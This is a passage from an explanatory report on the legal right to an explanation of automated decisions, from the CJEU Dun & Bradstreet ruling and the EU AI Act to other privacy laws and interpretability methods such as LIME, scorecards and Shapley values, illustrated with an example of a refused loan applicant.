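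Winning did not get her an explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough, although it had told her nothing new since. CK sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court had to enforce a duty whose content nobody had specified, so it appointed an expert, who drew up a list of what the company owed her:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
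- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, for instance an age band

To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated using the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR requires this much.

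On 27 February 2025 the CJEU answered that Article 15 gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. The judges first compared the language versions, found that "meaningful" can suggest useful, relevant, important or intelligible, and decided that these senses complement each other. The Czech and Polish versions use words for "logic" that translate as "procedure" and "principles". The ruling uses both terms, requiring a controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in reaching the result.

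The argument from purpose carried more weight. If people can't understand the reasons for a decision, their rights under Article 22(3) to express their view and contest the decision do not fully protect them, so the main purpose of the information in Article 15 is to make those rights usable. Selbst and Powles had proposed this functional test. The Court's reasoning also combines the two routes that Wachter and colleagues had described in 2017, since it located the right to an explanation in Article 15 and justified it by the right to contest in Article 22.

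The CJEU also cited Recital 71, but not as the source of the right, so it stayed within its own rule that a preamble has no binding force. However, it turned the recital's "should" into a "must" and did not discuss the drafting history. The judgment therefore gives those who found that history persuasive in 2017 no reason to change their minds about what the legislators intended. This makes no practical difference to a bank, because national courts now have to apply the Court's reading.

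Under the ruling, an explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must allow the person to understand which of her personal data the system used. The complexity of the operations does not excuse the controller from providing one. A complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise or intelligible enough. The information on the expert's list was therefore the wrong kind, at least as an explanation for CK.

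This applies to readable models too. Suppose the bank uses a linear model with forty features and sends the applicant its forty weights. An engineer could follow the calculation, but the applicant has not received an explanation if she has to work out for herself that two missed payments outweighed her salary. The bank would have to pick out the factors that mattered and describe them.

The CJEU suggested that one way of doing so is to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. It said the Vienna court could find this sufficiently transparent and intelligible for profiling of this kind. The bank might write, "If you had missed one payment last year instead of two, we would have approved the loan." This is a counterfactual explanation, which a bank can produce for almost any model. The CJEU left national courts to decide whether such an explanation is enough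 on the facts of each case.

The Court required less than Advocate General Jean Richard de la Tour had recommended in the independent opinion he gave the judges before they ruled. He thought the information should describe the criteria and their weighting, and be complete enough for CK to verify that there was an objective, causal link between the method and her result. The judges adopted his phrase about a genuine right, but they included neither weighting nor verification in their answer. They held that she could check her personal data through the ordinary right to see them, and that the company had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the one it had described to her.

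CK is entitled to a true explanation, since it must describe what the company "actually applied", but the ruling does not clearly entitle her to a way to check whether an explanation is true. Her case arose because she had apparently received a false one, and she noticed the error only because it was glaring. If the company had told her that her credit was poor and given a plausible but incorrect reason, she would probably have believed it.

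Loredan says the judgment unexpectedly resolved the academic debate and "arguably" confirmed the right. "Arguably" seems too cautious about whether the right exists, but how much detail it requires and who falls under it are still open questions. The judges assumed that Article 22 applied and did not discuss whether losing a 10-euro phone contract affects someone significantly enough to count under it.

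### Trade secrets

Under the 1995 Directive, trade secrets usually prevailed over the right to know the logic. Wachter and colleagues describe how this worked in several countries. The United Kingdom's Data Protection Act 1998 let a company withhold any part of the logic that was a trade secret. In Britain and France, companies had to disclose the factors they considered but not the exact weight of each. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice protected SCHUFA's scoring formula, including the weights, the statistical values and the groups with which the agency compared people. Austria's data protection commission was more open to disclosure and wanted to examine the conflict case by case. By the time of CK's case, however, an Austrian statute generally excluded access if it would compromise a business secret.

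Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. It can order full or partial disclosure, but the person must not be left with nothing. National statutes can't fix the outcome in advance, because the balance depends on the case.

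The company can also no longer decide for itself what counts as a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known in the relevant circles, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been kept secret through reasonable steps. A regulator can now test whether a weighting meets those conditions before considering whether to protect it. SCHUFA could no longer simply decline to go into detail, as it did in its reply to OQ.

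In his opinion for the CJEU, Richard de la Tour expected serious conflicts between explanations and trade secrets to be uncommon. He reasoned that people are not entitled to the algorithm, because most of them couldn't understand it, and that the simpler explanation they are entitled to should rarely reveal much. That is reasonable for a single refused applicant, but less certain for a lender that sends out thousands of explanations a year, each stating what would have changed the result. A competitor who collected enough of them could begin to reconstruct the model, though how many it would take is a technical question.

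The procedure depends on an official who can evaluate what the company hands over, a weakness the judges did not address. An official could check a points-based scorecard in a morning. If the company hands over a neural network, the official can run it on CK's data and see whether it reproduces her score, which would at least expose a false explanation, but the official can't tell from the weights whether the company's account of its "principles" is fair. The procedure is also slow. CK won her first judgment in October 2019 and waited more than five years for the ruling on what it entitled her to, after which the case went back to Vienna.

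### Could a black box comply?

The CJEU has told controllers what a person must receive but not what kind of model to use, and neither judgment mentions interpretable models. Loredan, who connects the right with the duty of data protection by design, therefore sets out how to build explanations for deep learning models without asking anyone to give the models up. So a bank might keep its neural network, run a post-hoc explanation method on each refusal, and send the applicant the result. That may satisfy some parts of the ruling but not others.

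The bank can easily tell her which of her data it used, because it knows what it fed into the model. With a neural network this may not be very informative, since the model will usually have used all of the data. The bank can also meet the requirement for a concise and intelligible form, because a post-hoc explanation can be a single sentence and is likely to be more readable than an accurate account of a long scorecard.

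The words "actually applied" are more demanding and come close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. A feature attribution often relies on a simplified stand-in for the model. If the stand-in attributes the refusal mainly to her income when the network relied mainly on her postcode, the bank has described a procedure that it did not apply. A counterfactual is safer in this respect because the bank can test it by changing the two missed payments to one and running the network again. If the network then approves the loan, the statement is true of the model, even if the model is unreadable.

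But a true counterfactual can still omit factors that mattered. The bank might have approved the same applicant if she had owed 4,000 euros less, or if she had lived two streets away. The bank chooses which of these to tell her, and it has an obvious reason to choose the debts. The explanation would then be accurate, but she wouldn't know that her address had counted against her, which may be the one thing she could have contested. If the explanation is meant to help people use their right to contest, a court could well decide that a single counterfactual chosen by the bank is not enough. It could ask for several, or for the main factors and their weights, as the Advocate General did.

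It is also a stretch to call a counterfactual the "principles" on which the bank lends, because it describes only how the model behaves near one applicant. The CJEU said that Article 15 forms a whole with the duties to inform people in advance under Articles 13 and 14, which suggests that the bank also needs a decent general account of its model. The bank could write this account from tests on all its applicants. The account would be approximate, and the court did not say in its judgment how accurate it must be.

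A black box with a post-hoc explanation can probably comply if the bank has tested the explanations against the model and can show a regulator the results. The burden is on the bank, and the model's complexity is no defence. A bank that uses a short rule list has much less to prove, so current law gives companies a reason to prefer interpretable models but doesn't require them. This is weaker than what Goodman and Flaxman suggested in 2016, but the legal part of their argument has held up better than their critics expected.

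The CJEU has not yet ruled on a model that its own makers could not interpret. The judgments refer to mathematical and statistical procedures, and the only detail they give about Dun & Bradstreet's method is the "equal weighting" it claimed to use, which suggests something fairly simple. In both cases the company could apparently have explained its score and chose not to. It would be harder to decide a case in which the company was willing to explain its score but unable to.

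### The proposed rewrite of Article 22

The law may change before a court reaches that question. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would reword Article 22. The article would state when solely automated decisions are allowed, on the same three grounds as now, instead of prohibiting them with exceptions.

The Commission's main substantive proposal would make the exception for contracts available whether or not a human could have made the decision. Currently, a bank may automate a decision if this is "necessary" for entering into a contract, and an applicant can object that it was unnecessary because a loan officer could have decided. Without that objection, more lenders could automate their refusals without asking for consent.

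The rewording would leave the right to an explanation largely intact. The Commission proposed no change to the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" in Article 15, and it kept the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, from which the CJEU derived the duty to explain. If anything, explanations would matter more, because more people would receive solely automated decisions and fewer could object to the automation itself.

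A separate amendment proposed by the Commission could make explanations harder to get. It would let controllers refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person is abusing the right for purposes other than protecting her data. A bank might make this argument against an applicant who wants to know why it rejected her so that she can sue. The argument should fail after Dun & Bradstreet, because the Court held that the main purpose of asking for an explanation is to contest the decision. But the applicant would have to defeat the argument before she received anything, and CK's case shows how long such disputes can take.

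The EU's data protection authorities responded to the package in their Joint Opinion 2/2026. The Council adopted its position on 21 October 2026, in document ST 14756/2026, and the Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The two institutions must then agree on a common text. Until they do, the current articles apply as the CJEU has interpreted them.

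## Design and explanation duties in other laws

Article 25 of the GDPR binds only the controller, so the GDPR places few duties on the company that built the bank's lending software. The European Union closed that gap in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act requires companies to design certain AI systems so that the people who use them can interpret the output, which is closer to what Goodman and Flaxman had in mind than anything in the GDPR.

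The AI Act is a product-safety law. The manufacturer of a lending model must meet set requirements before selling it, show that it has done so, and supply instructions, much as older EU laws require for machines and toys. These requirements can apply even to a system that uses no personal data. Privacy laws elsewhere mostly resemble the GDPR: they regulate what an organisation tells people and place few requirements on the model itself.

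### Article 13: interpretable to whom?

The AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A *provider* develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system professionally. A software company that sells a lending model is a provider, and the bank that buys and uses it is a deployer. A bank that builds and uses its own model is both. The strictest rules cover *high-risk* systems, including those for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, university admissions, public benefits and the credit scoring of individuals.

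Article 13(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use must include the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", its technical capacity to provide information that helps to explain its output.

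This is a design duty, but it covers only the output, which a person can interpret without understanding how the model produced it. Suppose the software gives the loan applicant a score of 0.31. To interpret that score, a loan officer needs to know that it means a 31% chance of default within two years, and perhaps that the scores are less reliable for people under 25. A provider can establish both facts about a neural network by testing it. The words "where applicable" also suggest that legislators expected some high-risk systems to have no means of explaining their output.

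The provider owes this duty to the deployer, so the refused applicant gets nothing from it directly. Article 13 calls for an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", but what is appropriate depends on the obligations in Section 3 of the same chapter. The bank's duty to explain its decision to the applicant is in a different chapter. A provider could therefore supply everything the loan officer needs to use the score properly and still leave the bank unable to tell the applicant why her score was high.

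Engineers have generally read Article 13 as a reason to add explanation tools. aai-institute's compliance guide, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, treats explainability techniques as a direct source of the information providers must supply. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose attaching a card to each post-hoc explanation to describe how far it can be relied on. Their sample card, for a model trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. It adds that this advice holds only as long as she does not open a checking account, and that a new job might change the result. They suggest that such cards could help providers comply with Article 13, and that a bank could use them to write its own explanations to applicants. If they are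 right, a black-box model can comply if its provider discloses the limits of its explanations.

Much will depend on technical standards that CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are still drafting. A provider that follows the finished standards will be presumed to comply with the Act. Gyevnar and colleagues, who studied the Commission's 2021 draft of the Act, doubted that these bodies had the expertise to consider human rights. They expected industry's influence to favour transparency that serves compliance over transparency that helps users. They also found no guidance on how to certify that a system is transparent, although many providers would be certifying their own systems.

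### Article 14 and the wording that was dropped

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An earlier draft would have required measures that let overseers "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of the system. Gyevnar and colleagues, who examined that draft, objected that this was surely impossible for a black-box model.

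Taken literally, the draft might have kept black boxes out of all high-risk uses. The adopted text requires overseers only to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of a system. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and to disregard or reverse it. The mention of tools suggests that legislators expected some of these systems to be hard to interpret and wanted overseers to have help, since a short rule list can be interpreted without a separate tool.

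Article 14 still gives providers some reason to choose an interpretable model. A loan officer who can override a score but can't tell what produced it has little basis for deciding which scores to override. A provider could meet the requirement with a post-hoc explanation, but only if the explanation is accurate enough for her to spot a mistake.

### Article 86: a right for the affected person

Article 86 is the part of the AI Act that resembles a privacy right. It is headed "Right to explanation of individual decision-making", so there can be no dispute about whether the right exists, as there was with Recital 71 of the GDPR. Article 86 differs from the GDPR in what triggers the right, who owes the explanation and what the explanation covers.

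According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right to an explanation arises when a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, apart from critical infrastructure. Article 86 doesn't include the word "solely", so a bank can't avoid it by giving its loan officers real discretion, as it can with Article 22 of the GDPR. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, a judgement that laws don't usually leave to the claimant.

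Under Article 86 of the AI Act, the deployer owes the explanation, even if it bought the system and knows little about it. This suits a bank that runs purchased software. It fits poorly when a bank buys finished scores from a credit agency, because the agency arguably deploys the system while the bank takes the decision, and Article 86 is written for a deployer that does both. The GDPR has handled this case better since the SCHUFA ruling.

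Article 86 of the AI Act entitles the person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The Court of Justice now reads the GDPR as requiring an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Under Article 86, the bank might write that the score counted for about half of its assessment and that the loan officer was also concerned about her debts. This would tell her what part the score and the loan officer each played in the decision, which an explanation under the GDPR might not. But Article 86 does not clearly require the bank to explain why she received that score. A court could still hold that an explanation without those reasons is not meaningful.

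Article 86 also applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right (Article 86(3)). Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that it therefore does not apply to credit scoring. Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive already entitles borrowers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of their credit assessment, including the logic of any automated processing and its effect on the decision. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026. Günther and colleagues, by contrast, use a refused loan applicant as their example of someone who may have rights under Article 86 "under certain circumstances".

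Górski is probably right about ordinary consumer loans, where Article 86 would add little. The words "only to the extent" still allow Article 86 to apply where the directive does not. Its main use is likely to be outside lending, for instance when an employer's software ranks a job applicant low and a manager, after some thought, rejects him. The GDPR would not entitle him to an explanation of the decision, because it was not solely automated.

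Another of Górski's arguments weakens the case for readable models. He thinks a consumer needs a justification, meaning reasons that show the decision to be legally acceptable, more than an explanation of how the model works. If the bank tells a man that his age of 55 contributed 40% to his rejection, he knows what the model did but not whether the bank was entitled to do it. An interpretable model makes that question easier to ask by showing that age was used, but it doesn't answer it. The Consumer Credit Directive helps answer it by regulating what the lender may take into account. Article 18(3) requires the assessment to rest on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. This rule governs how lending systems are built, and it applies to scorecards and neural networks alike.

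### When the AI Act's duties apply

The AI Act was due to apply generally from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the European Parliament and Council had adopted in June, postponed part of the Act. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 14, now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems covered by EU product legislation, such as medical devices. The Parliament and Council blamed late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

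Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which was not postponed. It has no date of its own, so under Article 113 it applies from 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, the rule in Section 1 of Chapter III that classifies systems as high-risk, does not apply until December 2027.

On one reading, people have had the right to an explanation under Article 86 since August 2026. The Parliament and Council referred only to Sections 1 to 3 when they explained the delay, and a bank does not need a technical standard to tell someone how it reached a decision. Anyone can already check whether a use is listed in Annex III. On the other reading, no system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies, so Article 86 covers no systems before then. The practical arrangements fit this second reading better. Article 26, which requires deployers to tell people that a high-risk system is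 being used on them, is also postponed, and so are the instructions that a deployer would use to write its explanation.

The date on which Article 86 starts to apply is unsettled. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, a page in an unofficial online edition of the Act, carries the date 2 August 2026 but gives no legal argument for it, while the same site's *Article 13* carries the later dates. The law firm Steptoe advises that the amendment does not change the date of any obligation it does not specifically address, which supports the earlier date, but its note does not discuss Article 86. A rejected job applicant could reasonably ask for an explanation now, and the employer could reasonably reply that the duty does not apply for another year.

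The grace period for older systems may matter more for design than the delay itself. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a provider that has lawfully marketed at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling that model without additional obligations, as long as its design does not change significantly. A software company could launch a black-box neural network for lending in November 2027 and keep selling it for years. Replacing it later with a readable scorecard would presumably count as a significant design change and trigger the full set of requirements. The grace period therefore gives providers a reason to leave existing opaque systems as they are, even though the law is intended to make systems more transparent.

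The amendment adding Article 4a eases the problem, raised earlier, that a lender can't easily check its model for racial proxies without collecting data on race. It allows providers and deployers of AI systems to exceptionally process such sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that Article 4a does not require anyone other than providers of high-risk systems to look for bias.

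### Privacy laws outside the EU

**Quebec** has the most specific duty to give reasons. Law 25 added section 12.1 to the province's private-sector privacy statute, in force since September 2023. It applies to any decision based exclusively on automated processing, however minor. On request, the business must tell the person which personal information it used and "the reasons and the principal factors and parameters that led to the decision". A general description of the system is not enough. The person must also have the chance to put her case to an employee who can review the decision. A lender could still use feature attribution to derive the principal factors from a black-box model, but it would be stating them as the reasons, so it would have a problem if they were wrong.

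California's privacy agency finished its regulations on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. These include decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A consumer can ask how the technology processed her information to produce its output and how the business used that output. The business can leave trade secrets out of its answer.

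The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To show that a human was involved, the business needs someone who knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This gives businesses an indirect incentive to choose intelligible tools, because if the staff can't interpret a tool's output, the business can't claim that they made the decision and owes consumers the notice and access that the regulations require. Our loan applicant would gain little from this, however, because California's privacy statute exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law. American lenders have to give reasons under credit law instead.

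**The United Kingdom** has moved away from the EU's approach. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Organisations may now make solely automated decisions in most cases, with tighter limits for those using sensitive data, but they must inform people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The statute treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, a test that EU regulators had set out only in guidance. UK law keeps the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", but British courts are not bound by the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling that this phrase gives a right to an explanation. They may take the ruling into account or return to the narrower reading that Wachter and colleagues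 proposed in 2017.

**Brazil**'s general data protection law, the LGPD, lets people request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, and it names credit profiles as an example. Under Article 20, the controller must also give clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures it used, subject to commercial secrecy. If it withholds them on that ground, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. This is a sensible way to handle secrecy, since an audit can reveal things that a letter to the applicant could not. However, Brazil removed the requirement for human review in 2019, so a bank may use another automated system to review the decision.

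**China**'s Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, comes closest to regulating the decision-making itself. Article 24 requires organisations to ensure that automated decision-making is transparent and its results are fair. People can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major impact on their rights and interests, and can refuse such a decision if it was made solely by automated means. The word "solely" appears only in the right to refuse, so the right to an explanation seems to cover decisions in which a human also took part. The law does not define what the explanation must contain. Separate rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, expressly encourage companies to make their rules for ranking and selecting content more explainable, but do not require it.

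Not every privacy law includes a duty to explain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* finds that India's data protection act entitles people to a summary of their data and of the processing, but not to any information about a decision. By contrast, the Council of Europe's modernised Convention 108 would give people the reasoning behind any data processing whose results are applied to them. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) calls the Convention's wording on explanation more generous than the GDPR's.

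| Law | What triggers the duty | What must be explained | Duties about design | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The logic involved, including the procedure and principles actually applied | Data protection by design, with no rule on models | In force, reform pending |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Marketing or putting into service a high-risk system | The system's output and limits, to the deployer | Output that deployers can interpret, and effective human oversight | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
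| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decision based on the output of an Annex III system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None | General date was 2 August 2026, effect before December 2027 unsettled |
| Quebec, Law 25 | Any exclusively automated decision | Data used, reasons, principal factors and parameters | Privacy impact assessment for new systems | In force |
| California regulations | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a significant decision | How it processed the person's data, and how the business used the output | Risk assessment, with no rule on models | Existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |
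| UK, 2025 Act | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The logic involved, and information about the decision | Data protection by design, with no rule on models | In force |
| Brazil, LGPD Article 20 | Solely automated decision that affects a person's interests | Criteria and procedures, subject to secrecy | Security by design | In force |
| China, PIPL Article 24 | Automated decision with a major impact | Not specified | General duty of transparency, and an impact assessment | In force |

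None of these laws requires an interpretable model. The privacy laws require an organisation to give an explanation but let it choose how to produce one, so any effect on design comes from the risk that it will be unable to do so. That risk is probably greatest in Quebec, where a business has to state the reasons for each decision, and smallest where it can claim secrecy or describe its system in general terms.

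Lawmakers have therefore adopted human interpretability as a design requirement mainly outside privacy law. The AI Act will require developers to design for the professionals who use an algorithm, whereas Goodman and Flaxman, among the first advocates of the requirement, wanted them to design for the people it makes decisions about. An applicant refused by a bank still depends on the bank to explain what the provider tells its staff in terms she can understand, and the provider has no clear duty to make that possible.

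## The methods researchers built, with a worked loan example

A bank that owes an explanation has to use methods from computer science to produce one. Researchers have built models that people can read, as well as procedures for explaining models that nobody can read. Most of them did not have people like the refused loan applicant in mind, which suggests that the law did not prompt their work.

### What drove the research

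LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is probably the best-known procedure for explaining a black-box model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented it in *Why Should I Trust You?* in February 2016, two months before the EU adopted the GDPR. They wanted to help people decide whether to trust a prediction, choose between models and find faults in them. In one example, a program that sorts newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist ones classified 94% of the test posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. Its accuracy fell to 57% on web pages about the same two subjects. Engineers want to find such faults whether or not a law requires an explanation.

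DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had its own reasons for pursuing explainable AI. It planned a programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). The call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (DARPA, 2016), gives two examples of people who need explanations: an intelligence analyst deciding whether to follow up an algorithm's recommendation, and an operator deciding how to use an autonomous system on future missions. Both use the system rather than being subject to its decisions. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) lists eleven teams that built explainable systems and a twelfth that studied the psychology of explanation. Some teams altered neural networks to learn more explainable features. DARPA also wanted models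 that are interpretable from the start, and procedures that experiment on a black box to infer a simpler model of it, for which it cited LIME.

Lenders were also interested in readable models before the GDPR. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) cites a 2011 technical report in which the American credit-scoring company FICO gives interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression.

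Some researchers did name the law as a motive. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call the need for a proper definition of interpretability "urgent" because EU law would require explanations by 2018. But the rest of their argument doesn't depend on the GDPR. They think people need explanations when they can't fully specify what they want from a system. A bank may want a fair lending model without being able to list every kind of unfairness in advance, so it can't test for them all. They also found more than 20,000 publications on interpretability from the previous five years on Google Scholar. The count is crude, but about four of those years came before the EU adopted the GDPR.

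Counterfactual explanations are the clearest example of a method designed with the law in mind. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* starts from a data subject who might want to understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. Yet Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell believed that the GDPR gave her no binding right to an explanation. They wanted companies to go beyond the law and offer counterfactuals for every automated decision, favourable or not. The method had a predecessor outside legal research. In 2013, David Martens and Foster Provost published a way to find the words that someone would have to delete from a web page before a classifier stopped labelling it "adult".

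Gyevnar and colleagues report that researchers in explainable AI have "continually used" the right to explanation to justify their design choices, and they cite four papers as examples. But such a justification doesn't always mean that the law motivated the work. Research that derives a method's requirements from the law, such as *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), came years after the main methods. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues wrote in *The explanation dialogues* (2025) that little was known about what legal experts expect of explanations. A field that had set out to satisfy those experts would probably have studied their expectations earlier. The GDPR seems to have given an existing field a new argument for its work and one method designed for the person affected by a decision.

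### Several goals under one name

Lipton presented his paper at the same New York workshop as Goodman and Flaxman. He complained that researchers called their models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant, and he found that they wanted interpretability for quite different reasons:

- to trust a model, which might mean expecting it to be accurate or just feeling comfortable with it
- to find causes, although the models learn only associations
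- to judge whether a model will still work when conditions change
- to get more information out of it than a bare prediction
- to check that its decisions are fair and ethical

A method can serve one of these goals and fail at another. A list of the words that a newsgroup classifier relies on helps an engineer debug it, but doesn't explain why people write as they do. Lipton thought that under the proposed European rules on contesting decisions, an explanation would have to make claims that someone could show to be false, and the organisation would need a way to change the decision if they were. He found that little of the published work on interpretability dealt with contesting decisions. He also warned that tuning explanations to satisfy people may produce ones that are plausible but misleading. He pointed out that humans already give such explanations, as when a university attributes its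 admissions to "leadership" and the word disguises racial discrimination.

A model's transparency can mean several things. It can mean that a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, that they can understand what each part of it represents, or that they understand the training procedure well enough to know it will settle on a single answer. A linear model with thousands of features fails the first test, and a long enough rule list can be harder to follow than a small neural network. A linear model whose features are complicated formulas fails the second test. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are inherently interpretable.

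### Models that people can read

Suppose the bank uses a logistic regression with only three features. The numbers are invented, and income is in thousands of euros a year:

z = −2 + 0.05 × income − 0.9 × missed payments + 0.1 × years at address

A high z is good for the applicant, unlike the risk score described at the beginning. It corresponds to a probability of repayment of

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

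The bank approves the loan if z is at least 0, which means a probability of at least 50%. (A real lender would want much better odds, but this cut-off keeps the arithmetic simple.) Our applicant earns 40,000 euros, has missed two payments and has lived at her address for three years:

z = −2 + 2.0 − 1.8 + 0.3 = −1.5

Her probability of repayment is about 18%, so the bank refuses her.

**Scorecards.** If the bank multiplies everything by 20, the decimals disappear. An applicant gets one point for each thousand euros of income and two for each year at her address, loses 18 for each missed payment, and needs 40 points for a loan. The woman has 40 + 6 − 36 = 10 points. She can check this by hand and see that she was 30 points short.

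This scorecard makes exactly the same decisions as the regression because the regression's weights happened to need no rounding. The bank would have to round a weight like 0.0473, which can change the result for people near the cut-off. Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin avoid this by having the training program search directly for a small number of whole-number weights that classify the past records well. Ribeiro and colleagues rightly object that a model with only five to ten features is no use for text, but that objection doesn't apply to a loan application.

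With a **rule list**, the bank could instead refuse anyone with two or more missed payments, then refuse anyone else who earns less than 35,000 euros, and approve the rest. The bank would refuse the woman under the first rule, without considering her income. A salary of 70,000 euros would get her the loan under the scorecard but not under this list, so the correct explanation for her refusal depends on which model the bank uses.

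A program can learn such a list from the records. To build a Bayesian rule list, one of the techniques DARPA cited as promising, the program first collects conditions that apply to a reasonable number of past borrowers, such as "two or more missed payments". It then tries different selections and orderings of these conditions to find a list that fits the outcomes well, preferring shorter ones. Each rule comes with an estimate of how often the people it covers repay.

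**Additive models.** An additive model keeps the sum but replaces each weight with a curve:

z = b + f₁(income) + f₂(missed payments) + f₃(years at address)

The training program learns the shape of each curve from the records, and the bank can plot all three. The income curve might rise up to 60,000 euros and then go flat, because people who earn more than that repay no more reliably. If the curves otherwise matched the scorecard, a higher income alone could raise this applicant's z to at most −0.5, so the bank would refuse her at any salary.

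Looking at the curves can also expose mistakes. Lipton describes a model from Rich Caruana and colleagues that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. They did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have endangered them. In an additive model, a doctor can see the asthma term and remove it.

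Readers can still misinterpret a readable model. Lipton points out that the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity. The bank's weight of −0.9 therefore describes how a missed payment changes the score, given the other two features. It doesn't measure how much a missed payment reveals about an applicant's character or even her finances.

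According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), review papers have wrongly treated older work on models like these as part of "explainable AI" and have failed to distinguish designing a readable model from explaining a black box.

### LIME: a straight line near one applicant

Now suppose the bank replaces its scorecard with a random forest. It can still feed in any application and read off a probability, and LIME needs nothing more than that. To explain the woman's refusal, the program takes these steps:

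1. It makes several thousand altered copies of her application, changing a different selection of features in each.
2. It runs every copy through the forest and records the probabilities.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is large if the copy closely resembles her application and small if it doesn't.
4. It picks a few features that matter most among the copies, and fits a linear formula to the forest's answers using only those.

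The weights in that linear formula are the explanation. If f is the forest, g the linear formula, x her application and u an altered copy, the program looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(u) × (f(u) − g(u))², where π(u) = exp(−D(x, u)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. A separate limit on the number of features keeps g short enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

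The three-feature model, whose workings are known, shows how accurate the line is. For small changes to the applicant's details, the line describes the model fairly well. It adds about 0.7 percentage points to her probability of repayment for each extra thousand euros and about 1.5 for each year at her address, and subtracts about 13 for each missed payment. But the model's probability follows a curve, so the line is less accurate for larger changes. If she used the line to work out her probability of repayment with no missed payments, she would get about 45% and expect another refusal, but the model would give her 57% and approve the loan.

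A larger σ would give a different line, and the method does not determine which σ is right for a loan applicant. The bank could therefore send her different explanations of the same refusal without changing its model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell give this as one reason for preferring counterfactuals. They found that such local models can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance even when there is only one variable. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the line fits the altered copies and showing the user that score. A bank could do the same, though an applicant would need some help interpreting the score.

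### Shapley values: sharing out the gap

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players, and the payout is the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) turned this into a general method for explaining models, called SHAP. Their reasons for wanting explanations include trust, improving the model and understanding the process it represents.

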